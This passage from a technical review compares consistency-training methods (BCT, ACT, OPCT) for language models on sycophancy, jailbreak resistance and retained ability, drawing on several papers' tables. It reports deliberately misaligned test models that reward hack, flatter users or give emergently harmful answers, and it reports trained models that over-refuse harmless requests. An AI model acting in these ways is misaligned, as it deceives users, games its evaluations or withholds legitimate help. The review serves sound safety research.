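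On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the method reduced harmful responses on HarmBench from 68.4% to 40.4%, while average reasoning accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. With STAR-1, which uses answers from a larger model, the harmful response rate was 56.6% and reasoning accuracy was 41.7%. On the 1.7-billion-parameter version, STAR-1 did slightly better on reasoning (65.0% against 64.4%) but worse on harmful responses (37.4% against 28.7%). Staying close to the original model therefore doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model performs, as Lee, Park and colleagues point out. Their method also needs prompts that people have sorted into harmful and harmless, and a classifier trained on labelled data.

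### Fresh and stale targets

Many developers reuse an older model's answers as training targets. Irpan and colleagues call these targets stale and compared them with fresh ones from the current model. For sycophancy, the stale targets came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows, in percentages, how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered the same questions without a suggestion. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

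| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Stale | Fresh | MMLU: before | Stale | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

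Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 23.9 points of accuracy when trained on stale targets and 1.2 points when trained on fresh ones. The stale targets also made it more sycophantic. It was the most capable of the five models, so imitating GPT-3.5-Turbo could lower its accuracy the most. But the gap in ability can't fully explain the losses, because the smallest model lost 8.2 points while Gemma 2 27B lost none. Irpan and colleagues leave open whether the damage comes from the older model's lower accuracy, its style or something else.

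For jailbreaks, the stale targets came from models only one generation older (Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the results were mixed. Each cell gives the percentage for stale targets, then for fresh ones.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 / 33.7 | 81.9 / 92.4 | 64.3 / 65.9 |
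| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1 / 11.0 | 69.9 / 89.4 | 81.1 / 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2 / 2.9 | 87.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 85.4 |

In every row, the targets that blocked more attacks also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The choice between stale and fresh targets seems to have mattered mainly because it changed how readily the model refused. Fresh targets gave slightly higher MMLU scores each time, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

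Training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that it keeps its abilities either. Han and colleagues also generated their BCT targets from the model being trained, but they report a case where accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 28 points. The next section describes their alternative.

### Seven methods on deliberately misaligned models

Fresh targets follow the model's current behaviour even when it is bad. To study the effect, Africa and Mani deliberately trained faults into models. They trained five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters five times on each of four faults, and two 70-billion-parameter models once on each fault, producing 108 misaligned models.

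Some models learned reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only handles the known test cases. Others trained on risky financial advice until they also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. A third set learned a spurious correlation, rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned ambiance. The sycophantic models trained on about 20 greatest common divisor problems in which the model confirmed the user's correct answer, and they went on to confirm wrong answers too.

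Each misaligned model then went through consistency training by one of seven methods. Five of them produce new answers to held-out prompts and fine-tune the model on the results:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
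- Multi-view consistency is the three-format filter described earlier.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the answer.

The other two methods were BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani report 602 training runs, but their totals for the four faults add up to 682, apparently because those totals include 160 BCT and ACT runs, while the 602 includes only 80.

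The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control that used four of the five models.

| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before consistency training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
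| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Plain self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on how many runs made a fault less common. Reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160, but sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174. Sycophancy fell in 2 of 20 runs with ACT and 7 of 20 with BCT. The BCT result is compatible with chance (p = 0.26), so the evidence that BCT itself increases sycophancy is weak.

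The large effects of BCT and ACT may also reflect general damage to the models. Models trained with BCT and ACT averaged 25.7% and 28.2% respectively on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other methods. A model that can no longer answer questions can't do much reward hacking, but it may still be counted as sycophantic, because the judge had to classify every reply to a wrong suggestion as either agreeing or correcting. The size of the damage is uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by model is hard to reconcile with these averages.

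### Selecting answers by score

Self-confidence and diverse decoding generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved when this kind of selection makes a fault more common. Let s be an answer's score, and define

η(s) = P( the answer is misaligned | its score is s )

Suppose a method draws k independent answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If η never falls as s rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random answer, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η never rises as s rises, both effects are reversed. This is because the best of k scores tends to be higher than a single score. The chance that all k scores are at or below t is P(S ≤ t)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows.

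For example, suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, and confident answers get the higher score. If 60% of the confident answers and 20% of the hesitant ones flatter the user, a random answer is flattering 40% of the time. With three samples, at least one is confident in seven cases out of eight, so the highest-scoring answer is flattering 55% of the time. If both kinds flattered equally often, selection would not change the rate of flattery.

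This gives developers something to measure, but it didn't explain most of the effects Africa and Mani found. When they sorted answers into ten groups by score, the misalignment rate usually varied by less than 10 points, so η was nearly flat. They also varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking on Llama 3.1 8B. Setting k to 1 leaves only one answer to pick, yet it lowered reward hacking about as much as any other value. With diverse decoding and self-rewarding, it lowered reward hacking the most.

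### What the targets do without selection

Africa and Mani therefore tested whether training on self-generated answers alone was enough. In their control, shown in the table, the model answered each held-out prompt once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then trained on these answers. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Several of the more elaborate methods did no better. Diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking much more than the control, so self-training doesn't explain all of their effect.

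Sycophancy barely changed in the control but rose with most of the other methods. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and scoring drive the rise, but their evidence is weak. Only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did (p = 0.042), and the control also sampled answers differently. Self-rewarding raised sycophancy by 6 points although it generates just one answer per prompt, so selection can't be the cause there. In another test, a separate reward model picked the best answer, as in many commercial training pipelines. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average.

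Africa and Mani generally prefer to explain the effects by a shift in distribution, in which the targets as a whole differ from what the model would usually write. In one experiment, they replaced half of the targets with another model's answers and measured the reduction in reward hacking. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model roughly doubled the reduction, from 19.5% to 39.0%, while answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model cut it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The two starting figures should have been the same, since neither run had any replacements, so the gap between them gives an idea of the noise. Even so, the stronger model's answers clearly weren't better targets here. Africa and Mani say that a complete causal explanation is still missing.

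They also suggest why the faults responded differently. Consistency training should weaken faults that come and go between samples and strengthen those that are stable. Suppose a method trains on whichever behaviour appears in at least two of three samples. A fault that appears 30% of the time would make up 22% of the targets, and one that appears 70% of the time would make up 78%. The sycophantic models always followed the same pattern of confirmation and praise, whereas the reward hackers tried many different tricks. But the numerical evidence for this compares answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, not answers from one model under different rewrites. And at 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average.

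### A rise in harmful compliance

Africa and Mani also used StrongREJECT, a test of requests that a model should refuse, where a higher score means more harmful compliance. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. In one appendix passage, they reverse the scale and describe the increase as restored safety, but in the main text they treat lower scores as safer.

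A starting score near zero is surprising for models that had just learned to misbehave. Their narrow training may have left some of them unable to give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. If so, part of the rise in score came from recovering that ability. BCT had the lowest average score after training, 0.015, but also the lowest MMLU accuracy.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training a model on its own answers to ordinary questions with training it on people's answers to the same questions. The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers. On one set of questions, this training improved safety at first, but safety later fell slightly below its starting level. Self-generated targets therefore erode safety less than human-written ones, but can still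 erode it if training runs long enough.

### Why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite

In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, BCT and ACT mostly reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that usually answered plain prompts well, so the training targets were mostly good. The deliberately misaligned models were already sycophantic, so the targets taken from their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too.

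This is plausible when the plain prompt itself invites flattery. If a user asks for feedback on a poem and the model calls every poem a masterpiece, the stored target is flattery. Training the model to give the same answer after the user adds "I think it's my best work" then makes the flattery more reliable. It is less plausible for the published arithmetic pair, where the plain prompt asks for a greatest common divisor, with no opinion to agree with. For BCT and ACT, general damage may therefore explain part of the rise.

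The result also depended on earlier training. Averaged over the five methods that generate new answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had already learned from human feedback to act as an assistant. Most developers making a chatbot safer start from an instruction-tuned model. Africa and Mani still recommend testing, because some developers apply consistency training before training on human feedback, and that feedback may not always protect a model equally well.

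In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah studied models whose earlier training had left misbehaviour that appeared only under certain prompts. BCT reduced this misbehaviour because the models behaved well without those prompts, so their responses could supply good targets.

Researchers can use deliberately misaligned models to show that a training method can make a known fault worse. They can also compare methods on the same fault, which they can rarely do with a released model. Anthropic reports that techniques from an exercise on a model with a hidden objective later informed its audits of production models. But researchers can't use deliberately misaligned models to measure how often the problem occurs in practice. A habit that a model picked up from 20 arithmetic problems may be shallower than one that developed over months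 of training on human preferences. Africa and Mani leave open how well their models represent naturally occurring faults, and they did not test models that deliberately deceive their developers.

### A check to run before training

Before training, the developer can measure how often the unwanted behaviour occurs on plain prompts and on wrapped ones. If training works perfectly and nobody filters the targets, the rate on wrapped prompts will become the original rate on plain prompts.

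| Rate on plain prompts | Rate on wrapped prompts | Effect of perfect matching | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | Falls by 55 points | Filter the targets and train |
| 60% | 65% | Falls by 5 points | Correct the plain behaviour first |
| 60% | 40% | Rises by 20 points | Don't use these targets |
| 5% | 7% | Falls by 2 points | Look for rewrites that affect the model more |

A filter helps less when the plain behaviour is bad. Suppose it removes 80% of bad targets and no good ones. If 5% of the plain answers are bad, about 1% of the remaining targets will be bad, but if 60% are bad, about 23% of the remaining targets will be.

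The developer should also check how stable the behaviour is by sampling several answers to each plain prompt and to several rewrites of it. Two models may each flatter 20% of poets, one by praising the same poems every time and the other by praising different poems each time. If the praised poems vary, a filter can find good answers to keep for every poem. If they are always the same, the filter rejects every answer about them, and the cases that most need correcting drop out of the training data. Targets for those cases have to come from elsewhere, such as answers generated with an added instruction, as in *ThinkSafe*, or answers written by people.

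If the method selects answers by score, the developer should label a sample and check whether the high-scoring answers are worse. None of these measurements has a proven record of predicting harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists as an open question whether consistency training can remove misalignment that is present from the start, and says that ideally researchers could identify harmful cases in advance. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurements after training. They have to do this on the model they intend to release, because reward hacking fell in most of the smaller models but rose in the largest.

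## Matching answers, activations or the model's own samples

After choosing the rewrites and targets, the developer chooses a training objective, which measures how much the model's behaviour on a wrapped prompt differs from its behaviour on the plain one. BCT compares the words of an answer, ACT compares activations, and OPCT (on-policy consistency training) scores answers that the model writes to the wrapped prompt. The choice of objective can change which requests a model refuses and which abilities it keeps, even when the training pairs are similar.

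For example, suppose the plain prompt is "Which planet has the shortest day? (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mercury, (D) Venus". The answer is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours. The wrapped prompt starts with "I think it's Mercury", an easy mistake because Mercury has the shortest year. The model answers with one letter, and its probabilities are as follows.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
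| Plain | 2% | 90% | 6% | 2% |
| Wrapped | 2.5% | 25% | 70% | 2.5% |

### BCT and the stored answer

Chua and colleagues introduced BCT in March 2024 because models' written reasoning was misleading. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo often wrote an argument for that answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers read 1,040 responses that followed a hint and, for most kinds of hint, found none that mentioned it.

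If y is the stored answer to the plain prompt x, BCT trains the model on the wrapped prompt x̃ by minimising

L = −Σₜ log π( yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Here yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that token, given the tokens before it.

In the planet example, the stored answer is usually "B". The model gives it a probability of 0.25 on the wrapped prompt, so the loss is 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11. Always storing the most likely answer keeps pushing "B" toward 100%, which makes the model more confident than it was on the plain prompt. Chua and colleagues stored random samples instead. About 6% of the samples for this question would be "C", and the average loss would be lowest when the model's probabilities on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain prompt.

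The training data had 10,000 pairs, half with written reasoning and half without. It also included 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers, so that the model would keep following instructions. The only hint in training was a suggested answer, worded in 64 ways and placed at different points in the prompt. A control model was trained on its own answers to plain prompts. The table shows how much each kind of hint influenced the models. Most figures are the rise, in percentage points, in how often a model picked a particular wrong option. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the figures are the percentage of answers that changed.

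| Hint | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained hints | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The control also improved, so only part of the gain came from pairing prompts. Training with varied wordings reduced the average influence of the untrained hints by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. Training against hints did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of the questions, which suggests that each kind of irrelevant change may need its own prompt pairs.

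Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake on purpose. When BCT pairs made up only 2% of 100,000 training examples, the effect on untrained hints was nearly as large as in the main experiment.

### ACT and the shared ending

After each layer, a Transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, called residual stream activations. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether making these activations match between the plain and wrapped prompts would help. They recorded the activations on the plain prompt and wrote them over the corresponding ones on the wrapped prompt, a technique called activation patching. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time without patching and 86% with it.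 Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%. The paper's main text describes patching every token position, but its diagram and a blog post by Irpan, Turner and colleagues limit the patch to the words that both prompts end with.

Patching needs the plain prompt, which isn't available when a user sends only a wrapped one. ACT therefore trains the model to produce the plain prompt's activations by itself. It minimises

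L = average over t and l of ‖ h(x̃) − sg( h₀(x) ) ‖²

where h and h₀ are the activations of the model in training and of the original model, at token t and layer l. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the plain side fixed.

Suppose that in one layer, at the word "Venus" in the last option, the plain prompt gives the numbers (2, −1) and the wrapped prompt gives (5, 3), though real lists have thousands of numbers. The squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25, and training moves (5, 3) toward (2, −1). The loss only trains the model to process the question as though the user had made no suggestion, and it doesn't include any answer.

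Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every token position, but the models' behaviour diverged. They don't give a reason. One possible cause is that the words "I think it's Mercury" have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so matching every position pairs them with unrelated tokens. Matching only the longest ending shared by the two prompts was more stable. In the planet example, that ending is everything after the suggestion, including the question and all four options.

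This makes ACT weaker when the added text comes last. If the user writes "I think it's Mercury" after the options, the shared ending may contain only a closing instruction or an end marker. Matching the earlier words wouldn't help, because these models process text from left to right and the activations for "Venus" can't reflect words that come later. Gupta and colleagues trained two small models with every suggestion at the front of the prompt, then tested them with the suggestion moved. When it came at the end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. BCT also worked less well, and made Llama-3.1-8B follow wrong suggestions more than before. A developer using BCT can vary the position during training, as Chua and colleagues did, but with ACT this helps only if enough text follows the suggestion.

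The squared distances can be very large. Africa and Mani report activations of 100 to 300 or more, and multiply the loss by 0.0001 to prevent overflow. Irpan and colleagues use the same factor and note that even small gradients from this loss can change behaviour a lot. In Africa and Mani's version, each training step runs the model on the plain prompt to record the targets, then on the wrapped prompt. If both runs use the model being trained, the targets shift as it learns. Irpan and colleagues instead take the targets from the original model.

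### BCT and ACT on the same five models

Irpan and colleagues compared the two objectives on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. The two did about equally well against sycophancy on the Gemma models. On Gemini, ACT raised the share of wrong suggestions the model avoided from 86.0% to only 86.7%, while BCT raised it to 89.2%.

The results for jailbreaks differed more. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after ACT and after BCT. ClearHarm contains harmful requests, which the researchers wrapped in jailbreaks. The part of WildJailbreak used here contains harmless requests that look harmful.

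| Model | Attacks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100.0 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

BCT blocked more attacks than ACT on every model but also caused more refusals. On XSTest, a second set of harmless requests, Gemini answered 89.5% before training, 77.9% after BCT and 81.4% after ACT. XSTest had only 86 prompts, so the drop after BCT is about ten more refusals, and the confidence intervals overlap. The drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance, even with only 105 prompts. Both tests consist of requests that look harmful, so refusals would rise much less in everyday use. The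 tests also measure only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was good.

The size of the trade-off depends partly on how the researchers chose which model to report. They trained each method with several learning rates and kept the run with the highest value of

F₁ = 2sh / (s + h)

on two separate validation sets, where s is the share of attacks blocked and h the share of harmless requests answered. On the final tests, BCT on Gemini averaged 94.3% for s and 75.5% for h, which gives 83.9%. ACT averaged 61.9% and 88.3%, which gives 72.8%. This formula gives both shares equal weight, although most users never attempt a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues say that other BCT settings gave milder protection with fewer refusals. They also left out the usual remedy, which is to mix in harmless lookalike requests with helpful answers. Gemini's 73.1% is therefore not a fixed price of using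 BCT.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, a common method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer was the model's response to the plain prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the wrapped prompt. On Gemini, this blocked about as many attacks as BCT, but the share of WildJailbreak requests the model answered fell to 63.8%. It also made Gemini more sycophantic in the sycophancy experiment, where the model avoided 73.0% of wrong suggestions, down from 86.0%.

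BCT and ACT seem to change a model in different ways. Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT moved its activations on plain and wrapped prompts further apart, and training it with ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. Using both at once on Gemini gave nearly the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss was scaled down so heavily that it had little influence. The methods also differed in their effect on style, with Gemini more often explaining its refusals after ACT, or playing along with a role while withholding the dangerous information.

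It is unclear how general ACT's weakness against jailbreaks is. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* compares four matching methods on five models, but its jailbreak tests leave out ACT.

### What a stored answer leaves untrained

A one-letter answer requires only one choice from the model, but a longer answer involves hundreds. Suppose the stored answer starts "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours", and the model tends to start its reply to the wrapped prompt with "You're right". BCT makes that opening less likely but never trains the model on what to write after it. If the model still starts that way, it may go on to defend Mercury.

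*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves a version of this claim for jailbreaks. Two models can have the same fine-tuning loss even if one always recovers from a bad opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently, but real networks share weights across openings, so training on one affects the others. The problem still appeared in an experiment where trained models continued the beginnings of 59 harmful answers. A model trained on fixed refusals became much less likely to refuse or deflect once the answer had begun by complying.

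OPCT trains on the openings that the model actually produces. The model writes an answer y to the wrapped prompt, and the frozen copy, which sees the plain prompt, computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Han and colleagues define the score of a token as

δₜ = log π( yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ) − log π₀( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

where π₀ is the frozen copy's probability. Training lowers the average score, so tokens with high scores become less likely. In the planet example, the scores are as follows.

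| Sampled answer | How often the model gives it | Score δ |
|---|---|---|
| B (Jupiter) | 25% | −1.28 |
| C (Mercury) | 70% | 2.46 |
| A or D | 5% | 0.22 |

The average score, 1.41, is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the frozen copy's. If training brings it to zero, the model will still answer "C" 6% of the time. Nobody has to store an answer, because the frozen copy only scores what the model writes.

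The direction of the divergence also matters. OPCT uses reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), while BCT with randomly sampled answers in effect minimises forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π). Suppose the frozen copy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the model in training gives one once in 20. The forward divergence is 0.05 and the reverse is 0.26, so reverse KL penalises this failure about five times as heavily. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives a similar reason for using reverse KL in safety training: the model should avoid answers its teacher is unlikely to give, but doesn't need to reproduce every answer the teacher might give.

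This method works less well on longer answers, because the useful correction comes mostly from the early words. Suppose the model writes "You said Mercury, and you're right, so the answer is C". The frozen copy assigns a low probability to "You said Mercury", because its prompt contains no suggestion. But once the text includes "and you're right, so the answer is", it may assign "C" a fairly high probability. *EOPSA* (2026) describes this problem in a related method, where the frozen copy's guidance becomes unreliable late in an answer that began badly. It also notes that giving the frozen copy extra safety instructions changes its writing style, and much of the training then teaches the model to copy that style.

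### How OPCT compared with BCT

Han and colleagues tested OPCT and BCT against sycophancy on three open models. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option the user had suggested. The last column shows how often the untrained model chose the same option without the suggestion.

| Model | Before | BCT | OPCT | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
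| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 5.7% |

Consistency training is unlikely to lower the rate much below the last column, because those errors occur without any suggestion. Of the additional errors caused by the suggestion, OPCT removed about three quarters and BCT a little under half. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. However, every suggestion in both the training data and the test was wrong, so the test can't show whether a model just avoids whatever answer the user names.

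For jailbreaks, the researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on another set. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed collection of attacks. A stronger test used an adaptive attacker, a language model they trained separately against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests.

The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT in this test. The abstract says BCT blocked 87% of attacks on average, but the introduction says the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests, and the results section puts the attacker's average success at 5%. The appendix table gives attack success rates of 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and 0% for gpt-oss-20b, an average of 9.6%. The introduction probably reversed the abstract's figure. The appendix is the most reliable source because it reports each model separately with confidence intervals. It shows that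 after BCT the attacker succeeded on 14 of the 83 requests against Qwen3-4B and 10 against Qwen3-8B, compared with none and one after OPCT. OPCT did better on the Qwen models in every version of the figures, but by the appendix's figures BCT also blocked most attacks.

The tie on gpt-oss-20b also needs a closer look, so the next table shows how jailbreak training affected the models' other abilities. Each cell gives accuracy before training, after BCT and after OPCT. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as keeping to a word limit.

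| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. Its perfect defence is therefore unimpressive, since a model that can't answer science questions is unlikely to give useful instructions for a crime.

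The paper's title claims "minimal capability degradation", which is fairly accurate for OPCT on gpt-oss-20b. But OPCT also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B's by 16 points on IFEval. The abstract's 28-point fall on MATH-500 after fine-tuning doesn't match any row of this table and probably comes from the sycophancy experiment. There, fine-tuning lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the same three tests by between 15 and 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original model's.

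The objective may not be the only reason BCT did so badly here. In the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues gave BCT a learning rate ten times that of OPCT and went through the 100 training prompts five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues went through a larger set once. Chua and colleagues filled half of their training data with ordinary instructions, but Han and colleagues describe no such mixture. With so few prompts and only refusals as targets, a model can easily learn to refuse everything. The gap might be smaller if the settings for both methods were chosen with equal care.

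BCT also trains the model to reproduce formatting errors in the stored answers. In an early version of the sycophancy experiment, gpt-oss-20b sometimes ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and the software stored the unfinished reasoning without marking it as reasoning. Training on these answers taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. The researchers removed them, which reduced the training set from 14,222 pairs to 12,266.

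OPCT also taught models to give safety warnings unprompted at least as well as fine-tuning did, when the training and test subjects differed. However, the test counts a refusal as a success. In the published example about cherry tomatoes for a toddler, the frozen copy was told to help and add the warning, but the trained model declined to give a recipe.

### Further evidence on training with the model's own samples

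*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) supports the case for training on the model's own samples, although it doesn't use plain and wrapped prompts. It transfers safe behaviour from one small model to another. The second model ended up safer when it trained on its own answers than when it trained on the first model's answers. Training on the first model's answers sometimes gave weaker protection than ordinary safety training.

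Akhondzadeh and colleagues use almost the same objective as OPCT, with three additions. They generate new attacks against the latest version of the model in each round, train only on answers that a judge model considers harmful, and add a second loss for ordinary requests:

L = L_attack + λ L_ordinary

For the second term, the model and the frozen copy receive the same ordinary prompt, so any difference between them is unwanted drift. λ sets how heavily training penalises that drift. On two models, this method blocked more attacks than an earlier defence that trains on fixed refusals, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Over-refusal still increased despite this penalty.

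*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead gives the frozen copy instructions that encourage refusal for harmful requests and helpfulness for harmless ones. The more the safety instructions changed the frozen copy's behaviour, the less harmful the trained model became, with no matching rise in over-refusal. The method requires someone to sort the requests into harmful and harmless first.

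### Choosing an objective

| Objective | What the developer needs | Main drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Stored answers and ordinary fine-tuning | Can cause many refusals and damage other abilities | Adding consistency pairs to an existing fine-tuning set |
| ACT | Access to activations, and prompts that share a long ending | Weak protection against jailbreaks on newer models | Sycophancy when the user's opinion comes first, or cases where extra refusals are costly |
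| OPCT | Fresh samples throughout training, and token probabilities from a frozen copy | Slower and more expensive | Long answers and attackers who adapt |

BCT is the easiest to use because it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Chua and colleagues ran it through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. ACT needs access to the weights but doesn't require the model to write any answers. OPCT requires the model to generate new answers at every step. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, six fine-tuning runs took about 2.5 hours and cost about $9, including the stored answers, while three OPCT runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50. Both costs are small for models of this size, but the ratio would matter for a much larger model.

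BCT is a sensible first choice, with a low learning rate, varied wording and plenty of ordinary instructions. OPCT is a sensible next step if attacks still succeed or other abilities suffer. None of the three objectives helps when there is no plain prompt to use as a reference. Chua and colleagues give the order of answer options as an example, since a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order. If only the decision should match and the wording can vary, RMCT may fit better because it matches how often an outcome occurs.

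No public report seems to describe a developer using BCT, ACT or OPCT in a released model. Irpan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, recommend BCT for simplifying training pipelines, but they describe experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, not a change to the product. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning account for most of the safety behaviour of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. BCT would fit into the fine-tuning stage, but the report doesn't say whether the training data includes any consistency pairs. Anthropic has described other changes to its alignment training, such as adding tools to the conversations in which Claude learns to avoid harm.

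## How training for agreement collapses, and how to prevent it

BCT, ACT and OPCT all train a model to treat two inputs alike, so all three risk collapse, which in a chatbot could mean refusing every request. Image researchers encountered this problem first, and some of their remedies also apply to language models.

### A constant output

Chen and He showed how quickly an encoder can collapse completely. Their loss compares the directions of two representations and reaches its minimum of −1 when they agree perfectly. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without a stop-gradient and changed nothing else. Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell to −1 almost at once. A linear classifier on the encoder scored 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, the same as guessing among a thousand categories.

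The useless encoder had the better loss, so monitoring the loss can't detect this failure. Chen and He instead measured the standard deviation of each output across photographs, which is zero for a collapsed encoder and about 1/√d for one that spreads its d outputs evenly. They also warn that chance-level accuracy doesn't prove collapse, because training that diverges gives the same score.

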